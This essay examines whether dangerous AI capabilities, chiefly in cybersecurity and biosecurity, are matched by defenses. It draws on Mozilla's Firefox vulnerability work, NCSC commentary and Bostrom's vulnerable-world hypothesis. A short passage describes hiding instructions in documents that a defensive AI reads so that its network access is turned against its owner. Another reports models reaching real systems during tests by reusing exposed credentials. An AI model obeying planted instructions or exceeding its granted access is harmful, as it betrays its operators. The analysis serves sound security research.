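# Does Every Dangerous Capability Arrive with a Matching Defense?

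## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

The symmetry argument is the claim that a capability which helps attackers helps defenders at least as much, so its spread does not raise overall harm. People make it about many technologies, and now most often about artificial intelligence (AI). In a typical exchange, one person worries that AI could help a small group, or even an individual, design a pathogen and start a pandemic. Another answers that AI will also design the vaccine. People give similar replies to worries about hacking, fake videos and armed drones.

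If the reply is right and dangerous capabilities arrive with matching defenses, governments and AI developers have little reason to hold those capabilities back. If the defenses come late, or reach only some people, early release harms those who don't have them.

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The capability is dual-use, meaning usable for both harmful and protective purposes.
2. Defenders are at least as able to use it as attackers are.
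3. Therefore its spread does not raise expected harm, which is the harm of each possible attack weighted by its probability.

In computer security the first premise is easy to support. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) contains matching lists of offensive and defensive AI skills, which overlap heavily. An AI system that can run penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, finds weaknesses that a defender can repair or an intruder can exploit. Anthropic found the same overlap in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that they had not trained the model specifically to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairs. Anthropic gave this overlap as a reason for optimism when it announced Project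 Glasswing, its program to offer the model to selected defenders first.

The premise can fail elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the example of uranium enrichment. If scientists had published the methods in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities but hardly more able to protect their own, because centrifuge designs do not help anyone build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe call such knowledge offense-biased.

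The second premise depends on what "able" means. A defender needs access to the tool, the skill to use it, and the money and authority to change whatever is vulnerable. Shevlane and Dafoe add that newly published knowledge makes the most difference to people of moderate ability, who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. Publication helps attackers more if this group is mainly petty criminals, but may help defenders more if it is mainly technicians at ordinary companies.

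Even when both premises hold, the conclusion can fail. For example, suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and one in ten succeeds, so 10 succeed. A new tool lets attackers make 1,000 attempts, but it also lets defenders cut the success rate to one in a hundred, so 10 attacks still succeed. Now suppose only half of the targets have the defensive tool and attackers spread their attempts evenly. The protected half suffers 5 successful attacks and the unprotected half suffers 50. If the attackers work out which targets are unprotected and make all 1,000 attempts there, 100 succeed, which is ten times the original number even though the tool improved both sides equally.

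*The dual use gap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of this objection. It argues that if AI makes attackers and defenders better by the same factor, the effects do not cancel, because mistakes matter more and anyone without the defensive tools is in more danger. The objection is strong where only some targets have the defense, but it goes too far as a general rule, since the gains in the sum above do cancel when every target has it.

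The argument is only about harm. A technology might increase the harm from attacks and still be worth having for its other uses. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe set those benefits aside and treat the effect on security as one factor in a decision about publishing.

### A weak version and a strong one

People use "defenders will have it too" to make two different claims. The weak claim is that some defense against the new capability exists or will exist, and the strong claim is that harm will not rise. The weak claim is true of most threats, but a hospital or a household can learn very little from it about how safe it will be next year. Only the strong claim supports the conclusion that nobody needs to restrict a capability.

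People often use evidence for the weak version to support the strong one. The history of fuzzers is an example. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, which can point to security flaws. When fuzzers first came into wide use, some people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues write that attackers did. They add that fuzzers are now a standard part of defense, and that the OSS-Fuzz project runs them to help secure important free software. From this they expect that language models will also "eventually" benefit defenders more than attackers.

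That history shows that a tool can end up favoring defenders, but not how much damage attackers did in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous regardless". They therefore hold the strong version for the long run but not for the next few years. Quoting only their long-run forecast leaves out the part that matters most for a decision about release.

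Lists of countermeasures can lead to the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, includes a table of possible protections. For biological attacks, it lists screening synthetic DNA orders, early detection networks and vaccine stockpiles; for cyberattacks, it lists offline backups and isolating infected machines. According to the accompanying text, there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related threats. The table is good evidence that defenders have options, but for most of them nobody has measured whether they would keep harm at its present level.

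### Four questions to put to a defense

Four questions help to tell a defense that merely exists from one that keeps harm down:

- Does it exist?
- Does it arrive in time?
- Does it reach the people exposed?
- Does it reduce the harm enough?

Shevlane and Dafoe use similar tests to judge whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether an effective solution is available, how hard or costly it is to spread, and how readily people will adopt it.

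To see how the questions work, suppose a tenant learns that a stranger has copied her apartment key. A defense exists, because a locksmith can change the lock. Whether it arrives in time depends on the exposed period, the time between attackers gaining a capability and the defense against it being in place. Here that period began when the stranger made the copy, which may have been weeks before she found out. The new lock protects her but doesn't help a neighbor whose key the stranger also copied without the neighbor knowing. Another question is whether the defense reduces the harm enough. The new lock makes the copied key useless, but a burglar can still break a window.

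Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have locks that a single master key can open. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe quote his judgment that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the whole system with one that has no master key. A full defense therefore existed on the day of publication, but it was expensive, and someone had to install it by hand in each building, which then lost the convenience of a master key.

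Blaze came from computer security, where researchers commonly publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix, or patch. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice usually makes sense for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and many programs install it automatically over the internet. On their account, all four questions have favorable answers for an ordinary software flaw, which helps explain why people with a software background tend to find the symmetry argument natural.

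Defenses against other threats fail at different points. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, so the difficulty begins with finding a defense; Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as their example. They also describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Software might well detect a synthetic voice, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, paying for large amounts of computation, and interrupting genuine conversations with false alarms. The defense may therefore never reach the person who picks up the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which few would want to "patch".

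The person who said that AI will make the vaccine has answered the first of the four questions. They have not said how soon the vaccine would come, who would get it, or how many people would fall ill before it arrived.

### Measuring the offense-defense balance

Researchers often frame this question as one of offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. If, for every extra dollar an attacker spends, the defender must spend three to stay as safe as before, the balance favors offense.

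The idea comes from the study of war between states. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978 to assess how likely states are to fight. When defense takes fewer resources than attack, states have less to gain from attacking. A rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in computer networks, although Lohn finds no consensus among scholars.

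The balance between offense and defense is hard to express as a single figure, partly because people disagree about what to count. Lohn lists money, damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as when defense requires someone to remember thirty passwords. Even the monetary costs are uncertain. In earlier work, Lohn and coauthors collected cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that varied by a factor of about a million.

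Attackers also want different things. Criminals lock up a company's files and demand a ransom, spies collect information quietly for years, and thrill seekers break in out of curiosity. A good offline backup lets the company restore its files without paying, but it doesn't protect against spies. Defenders also have different resources. A large bank can keep skilled staff on watch around the clock, which a small firm can't afford. So a claim that "the balance favors defense" can be tested only if it specifies the attacker, the goal and the target.

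Most serious actors are both attackers and defenders. Lohn describes how governments break into rivals' networks partly to learn of planned attacks and disrupt them. A better tool for breaking in therefore helps both attack and defense.

Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably not feasible, or even desirable, and that it is more useful to ask how AI will change the current situation. This suits the symmetry argument, since its strong version is a claim about change. Cyberattacks may already be too easy, but the strong version could still be true if AI didn't make them easier.

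### Terms for software flaws and AI models

Timing matters so much in computer security that the field names flaws by it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. An N-day is a flaw that has been publicly disclosed or fixed but remains on systems that have not been updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the affected systems. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, explain that publishing a fix can help attackers during this gap, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then exploit it on systems that have not been updated.

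For AI models, the important distinction is who holds the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Users reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Open weights let more defenders inspect and adapt a model, but they also make it easier for attackers to remove its safeguards.

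Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) bases its framework on this comparison. A model that repeats what an encyclopedia contains adds little risk, however alarming the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions about relying on the measure release by release, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

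### Where the positions part

Most participants in the debate take one of three positions. Some hold that defense keeps pace with offense or gains on it. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to favor cyber defense because it is good at detection and poor at deception. Others hold that better tools do not remove attackers' advantage. A third group, which includes Lohn, thinks the outcome depends on circumstances, above all on how much defenders invest and how soon. Lohn examined nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for an offensive one, and found no single answer. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he works, describes a defensive advantage in its summary of his study as possible but "far from guaranteed".

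One disagreement is about how many chances each side gets. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so a defender who wants complete security must find and fix them all. But the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that most attacks take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. Both observations are correct, and which matters more depends on whether anyone is watching the network and how much damage an intruder can do before someone responds.

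People also disagree about how well lessons from software apply elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to exploit physical systems or social habits, which are slower and harder to change than code. Generalizing from software patches will therefore leave someone more hopeful about defense than generalizing from master keys.

The camps also differ over time and money. Carlini and colleagues are confident about the long run but worried about the transition, so how reassuring their view is depends on how long the transition lasts. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that applying their result to companies assumes the companies will actually spend the money. If a defender invests nothing, any attacker who invests will win, whatever the technology.

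Finally, people differ over whose safety settles the question. *The dual use gap* expresses doubt that the "us" in "AI will defend us" includes schools, small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. A country's total losses could fall while losses for these groups rose. Judging by the total, someone could conclude that defense had kept pace, but a school that had lost its records would have good reason to disagree.

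## The case that defense keeps pace

The best-known supporters of the symmetry argument all prefer wide access to AI over restriction, but they expect defense to keep pace for different reasons.

### What its supporters claim

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a short version of this case in an interview with TIME in early 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen if anyone could download powerful models and attack turned out to be stronger than defense. LeCun answered that the models of the time gave no real help to people trying to make bioweapons, but he accepted that future systems were "a different story". For those, he said, developers could either keep the technology secret and hope that "the bad guys" never got it, or open it as widely as possible, so that progress was fast and the bad guys always trailed behind. He preferred the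 second strategy, which would set "my good AI against your bad AI".

LeCun compared the good systems to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if models were open. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons, and when the interviewer asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. His argument doesn't resolve the objection. He expects the good side to have better AI, but releasing a model to everyone gives both sides the same one. The good side's lead would have to come from something else, such as more computing power or more people.

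LeCun has since put more weight on a separate claim, that AI is less dangerous than people say. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called the cyber and biological dangers "very widely overstated". That June, after the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, he compared the move to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). If the dangers are small, it hardly matters whether good AI can beat bad AI, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

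The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z. He dismisses several common fears about AI but agrees that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He thinks a ban is hopeless, because AI is only "math and code" and stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. He would instead enforce existing laws and use AI for defense, since the capabilities that make it dangerous also make it powerful for defenders. He argues that the world would then be "much safer" than it is today.

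This goes beyond the strong version of the symmetry argument, because Andreessen expects harm to fall. But he expects this only if all the effort that people now spend on trying to ban AI goes into defense. For example, his answer to fake videos is a system of cryptographic signatures that lets people verify real ones. Someone has to build that system separately from improving video generators, and publishers and viewers have to adopt it.

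Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more limited claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that giving defenders powerful AI "often improves the offense-defense balance in their favor", and their main evidence comes from software security. They also rely on defenses that stop an attack before it causes harm. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would stop fraud with email filters, browser protections and staff training. Against biological weapons they favor controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

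A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan were more guarded. Businesses adopt new technology slowly because they have to change how they work, but attackers can do harm without making such changes. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at "real risk", and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They argue that society can make defense keep pace if it invests in it, and that doing so would do more good than trying to keep AI in few hands.

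The difference affects what would count as evidence against each argument. If a group used an open model to make a pathogen and no vaccine arrived in time, that would count against LeCun's claim that good AI will defeat bad AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laboratories and suppliers should have stopped the group earlier, and that governments had neglected controls at that stage.

### More defenders, with more money

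Most people don't want to rob banks or spread disease. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman put to LeCun the idea that people are "fundamentally good", so AI that makes them smarter "just empowers the goodness in humans". Defenders also tend to be richer, since a government or a large software company can outspend almost any criminal gang. Supporters of open-weight models add that wide release lets more defenders take part. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, makes this argument in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*.

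Having more defenders helps most when each one's work protects many people. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), more than 100 people contributed code to a campaign to repair the Firefox browser that spring. Hundreds of millions of people use Firefox, and each fix protects everyone who installs the update.

When every organization has to protect its own network, more defenders also means more targets. A thousand small firms with one part-time technician each do not have the protection of a thousand-person security team. Wealth does not guarantee safety either. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, whose owners had far more money. The argument therefore holds when defenders can pool their work and put their resources where the attacks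 fall. Anthropic expects the advantage to go to whichever side "can get the most out of these tools", which depends on how well each side uses them as well as on its size.

### Testing your own systems first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps defenders mainly because they control the systems under attack. Defenders can search their own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses to test open-source software. An outsider attacking a company's private network usually has much less information.

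The difference in information between Mozilla and attackers is small, because anyone can read Firefox's source code. Mozilla's advantage is that it can change the code. Some researchers had broken out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a website's code, by tampering with shared templates that other parts of the program rely on. Mozilla froze the templates so that nobody could alter them, rather than repairing each case separately. When it later used AI models to attack the browser, Mozilla saw them attempt this route many times without success.

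Defenders may also have the easier task. They can repair a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas an attacker must also turn it into an exploit, a working attack. Anthropic measured this difference in early 2026, after its researchers had spent two weeks searching Firefox with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. They asked the model to write exploits for the flaws they had reported. After several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it succeeded with two, and those worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model gave defenders the advantage, but warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last.

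The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them closed quickly. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing working exploits and could combine several flaws in one attack, as heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* (2026) noted. Defenders can therefore no longer count on attackers being unable to exploit the flaws they find.

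Defenders' remaining advantage is time. The owner of a program can check new code before releasing it, when attackers can't yet exploit its mistakes, and Mozilla plans to scan each change as its programmers add it. For code already in use, defenders need to get the tool before attackers do. Mozilla did, because Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. LeCun's strategy of opening the technology as widely as possible would have given attackers the model on the same day. Mozilla also found serious flaws with public models, so its success did not depend entirely on early access, but its largest batch of discoveries came from the restricted model.

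### Spending that follows the threat

A new weapon looks most dangerous when people imagine it used against today's defenses. Rifles accurate at half a kilometer made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but presidents now ride in armored cars and speak from behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would stop losing carriers because it would buy any countermeasure that worked and cost less than the ships it saved.

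A company can justify spending more on defense when an attack would do more damage. Suppose a new kind of attack would cost an unprepared company $2 million a year. For $300,000 a year, the company can buy protection that cuts its losses to $200,000. Its total cost is then $500,000, a quarter of what a forecast that assumed its old defenses would have predicted.

This argument is a good reply to people who multiply the damage of one successful attack by the number of possible targets. It is weaker support for the claim that harm will not rise, since the company in the example is still $500,000 a year worse off than before the attack existed. The argument implies a limit on lasting harm, but that limit may be well above the present level.

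Even the ceiling depends on the incentives of those who could pay for protection. If a software flaw causes a hospital to lose its records, the software's maker may lose nothing, so it has less reason to spend on protection. A 2026 expert consultation by the US National Academies warned that AI capability is advancing faster than the means to secure it, and that incentives are "often misaligned with long-term resilience". Governments can also be slow to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, a threat they have known about for generations.

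Adjustment also takes time. A company that loses $2 million in the first year can buy protection in the second. If a new pathogen killed millions of people in its first outbreak, better defenses afterward would not undo the loss. The argument works best for threats that come as many separate attacks, each small enough for the victims to survive and learn from.

### A finite stock of flaws

The most ambitious argument for defense is that AI will let defenders find and fix every serious flaw. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, made this case in April 2026 in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. He writes that the software industry has so far fought attackers "to a draw", but that now "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Until now, companies thought a browser without exploitable flaws was unrealistic, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for all but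 the richest attackers.

His evidence comes from Mozilla's use of better models. Firefox 148 fixed the 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Mozilla found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, which means that ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One flaw its AI search found was 20 years old.

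Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April 2026 releases. It had fixed roughly 60 to 70 in each of February and March, and the monthly average in 2025 was 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). April's total therefore roughly equaled that of the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's AI search system found about 345 of the flaws, outsiders reported 41, and older methods such as fuzzing accounted for most of the rest.

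Attackers can use such models too, so it is not obvious why cheap discovery should favor defenders. Holley explains this by the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that only skilled people can find. Suppose a browser contains 100 flaws of the second kind, and each takes an expert three months to find. An attacker who needs only one flaw can have it in three months, but the defender needs 25 years of expert work to find them all, so most stay in place. Now suppose a model can find each flaw for $1,000. Finding all 100 costs the defender $100,000, which is still a hundred times what the attacker pays for one, but a browser maker can afford it. Once it has fixed them all, the attacker has none left to find.

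The example supports this case only if the number of flaws is limited and the model can find all of them. Holley concludes that "the defects are finite". He reports that Mythos Preview has found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. Some commentators expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaw, but Holley doubts it, because programmers designed Firefox in separate parts so that people could reason about whether each one works correctly. On whether the model can find all the flaws, he reports that Mozilla has found no type that people can discover and Mythos Preview cannot.

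Mozilla's bug counts don't yet establish Holley's view, because a rising count may mean only that the company has become better at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, which Anthropic had searched with Opus 4.6 only weeks before. Part of the increase came from Mozilla's improved search system, but a stronger model might still find another large batch. In its follow-up in May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. The evidence for Holley's view would be stronger if a much more capable model searched the whole browser and found very little.

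The counts can also overstate how exposed Firefox was. A single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over a user's computer, because an attacker must also get past the sandbox and other protections. Mozilla treats any flaw with certain warning signs as dangerous and fixes it, generally without building an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it.

Programmers keep adding code, so the number of flaws falls only while they remove flaws faster than they create them. Holley raises the most serious form of this problem in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as models get better at finding them. He calls human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems. His forecast therefore depends on programmers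 keeping their code simple enough to check, even when AI could more easily write something complicated.

It also depends on someone doing the repairs. heise online pointed out that Mozilla's vision can come true only if all software is inspected the same way and fixed quickly, and doubted that this would happen. An abandoned program's flaws are also finite, but nobody is left to fix them, so making them easier to find mainly helps attackers. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the 271 Firefox flaws as his example of what defenders can do with AI, yet he expects attackers' use of it to make the world "much more dangerous".

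## The case that attackers keep an advantage

Schneier's expectation could hold even if defenders have AI too, because attacking and defending are different jobs and the same tool may help with one more than the other. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, although they think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. There are five main reasons to think attackers have the easier job, and defenders have an answer to most of them.

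### One success among many attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, and sometimes needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 attempts and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success for each, that is about 10 percent. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts and lets defenders halve each attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 39 percent. To hold it at 10 percent, defenders would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth of its original level.

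This matters most when a single success would be a disaster. A shop that loses $200 to each fraud can set its prices to cover the number it expects in a year, but the operator of a chemical plant has to worry about even one successful attack.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If attackers try 10,000 stolen passwords at a company that has started asking for a second proof of identity, every attempt may fail for the same reason. But attackers who learn from each failure improve their chances on the next attempt.

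The usual answer to this arithmetic is that most attacks take several steps, so a moderate improvement in defense at each step can add up to a large one overall. Guo and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from studying the target to the final theft or sabotage. If six of them leave traces that the defender could notice, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all six is 26 percent. If better monitoring lowers the chance at each step to 60 percent, the overall chance falls below 5 percent.

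AI may make some of those traces easier to see. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers who have AI agents carry out their attacks give up stealth for speed. That gives defenders more to notice but less time to react.

The length of the attack chain is also becoming less of an obstacle in itself. A long chain protects a network only if a person or system can interrupt it in time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking range, or simulated target, that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, although it contained no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which calls on organizations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and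 install patches within hours.

### Mistakes cost defenders more

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

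*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that attackers can readily tell whether they have succeeded, because an exploit works or it doesn't, and malware that has taken hold "calls home". Automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work, however, "doesn't always have a clear success state". If a company adds a firewall rule and then sees no break-ins for a month, the rule may have stopped an intruder, or nobody may have tried to get in.

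Failure also has different consequences for the two sides. A failed attack may have none for the attacker, but defenders work on systems that people are using. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect to the office, or a firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Some board members, he writes, would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defense that does the same.

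Chismon does not tell defenders to avoid AI. He advises them to start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. For anything more ambitious, he offers five things to consider:

- how many systems the action reaches
- how much harm a mistake could do
- how critical the affected systems are
- how predictable the result is
- whether someone can reverse it

By this standard, letting an AI system block one suspicious email is much less risky than letting it change the settings of every computer in a hospital.

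The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defense safe enough to deploy, and he expects this to take "time, effort, and research". Until then, he wants organizations to keep improving their security "the traditional way". Recent incidents support that advice, because organizations could close most of the openings involved without AI. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

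The essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* similarly argues that AI models' errors hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can ask for twenty versions of a fraudulent email and send only the best. Anthropic's model sometimes invented login details during an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025, but the attackers could carry on. A defender who acts on invented details may shut down the wrong machine. A tool that works 99 percent of the time would serve an attacker very well, but a defensive system that makes 1,000 decisions a day with that accuracy still makes ten mistakes a day. If one in ten of those interrupts a service, the defender has an outage every day.

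Attackers can also target defensive AI. An intruder may hide instructions in a document or message that the AI reads, and so turn its wide powers over the network against its owner.

The essay is still fairly hopeful about the long run. Defenders control the sensors, the rules and the record of what normally happens on their networks, so they can use a model to generate many possible responses but carry out only those that pass a check and are reversible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), however, describes advanced AI tools as still unreliable, hard to validate and hard to embed safely in working systems.

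Chismon's argument applies much less to defensive work done away from live systems. When Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws, a crash in a test was as clear a signal for the defender as a working exploit is for an attacker. There is some evidence that this kind of work helps beyond one browser. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

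Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but only because more flaws were disclosed. The number exploited did not change, so the result is better evidence that more disclosure did no harm than that attacks became rarer. The firms are also among the best equipped in the world, and they had the model before the public did.

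### Every site needs its own repair

Once someone has written an exploit for a widely used program, copying it takes almost no money or effort. The defense has to reach every place the program runs, and someone in each place has to pay for it and accept the disruption.

Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install a fix. Staff have to test the new version, which may conflict with other software the hospital depends on. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program and each needs two days of a technician's time to install a fix. Together they spend 2,000 working days, or about eight years of one person's work, on a flaw that an attacker may have learned to exploit in a week.

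Automatic updates avoid most of this work, and AI may shorten what remains. Guo and colleagues expect AI to write tests, correct settings and identify conflicts between programs, but in 2025 they found no research specifically on using it to install security fixes.

Some researchers have tried to measure how hard attack and defense are without this delay. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems at the same time, and had to keep those systems running. It offers the results as a counterpoint to the view that AI currently favors attackers. Both sides worked under the same conditions, so the contests are a fair test of the technical work, but they left out the slow installation of patches that gives attackers much of their advantage in a hospital. The paper recommends adding such obstacles to future tests, for example by requiring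 several stages of approval for patches.

Even a defender willing to do the work may be unable to get the tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a country whose adversaries attack with the most advanced models while its own defenders lack them because of price, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision. Getting better at installing patches would not solve that problem.

### Losses that fall on someone else

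Suppose a software maker could prevent a flaw by spending $1 million. If it doesn't, its customers will lose $5 million, but the maker will lose only $200,000 in sales. Spending the money would leave the maker and its customers $4.2 million better off in total, yet the maker saves $800,000 by doing nothing. A better tool for finding flaws might cut the cost of prevention to $500,000, but the maker would still do nothing, because that is more than the $200,000 it would lose.

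The physicist Michael Nielsen describes many kinds of safety as approximately public goods, which protect people whether or not they have paid. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he writes that current markets undersupply such goods. For instance, a company that removes malware from its computers also protects strangers whom an attacker would have reached through them, but those strangers don't pay the company.

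Buyers can also underspend. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organizations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses, and called for urgent investment. The organizations will bear some of the losses from attacks themselves, but when a hospital saves money on its computers, its patients also bear the risk.

Economists' standard answer is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. In the example, a charge equal to the customers' losses would give the maker a good reason to spend the $1 million. Nielsen suggests that governments could tax AI companies in this way, including for harm done with open models they have released. He also sees difficulties. Open and closed models can both bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, so a tax on the harm alone could discourage useful work. Harm that hasn't happened yet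 is also harder to price. And if a disaster costs more than a company is worth, a tax charged afterward can't recover the full cost from the company.

### Destruction with no practical countermeasure

So far, defenders have always had some way to respond, even if it was slow or expensive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy and no device could protect against it.

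Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine instead that anyone could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

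In this imaginary history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closes the physics departments, the students sent home start to wonder what it is hiding. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. The authorities confiscate batteries and ban the production of glass, but people already have too much of both at home. Extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, harsh policing and constant surveillance eventually bring the attacks under control.

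Having more defenders than attackers would not help much here, because even if every peaceful citizen built a bomb, those bombs would not protect a city from an attacker's. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a terrible crime, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation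 as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

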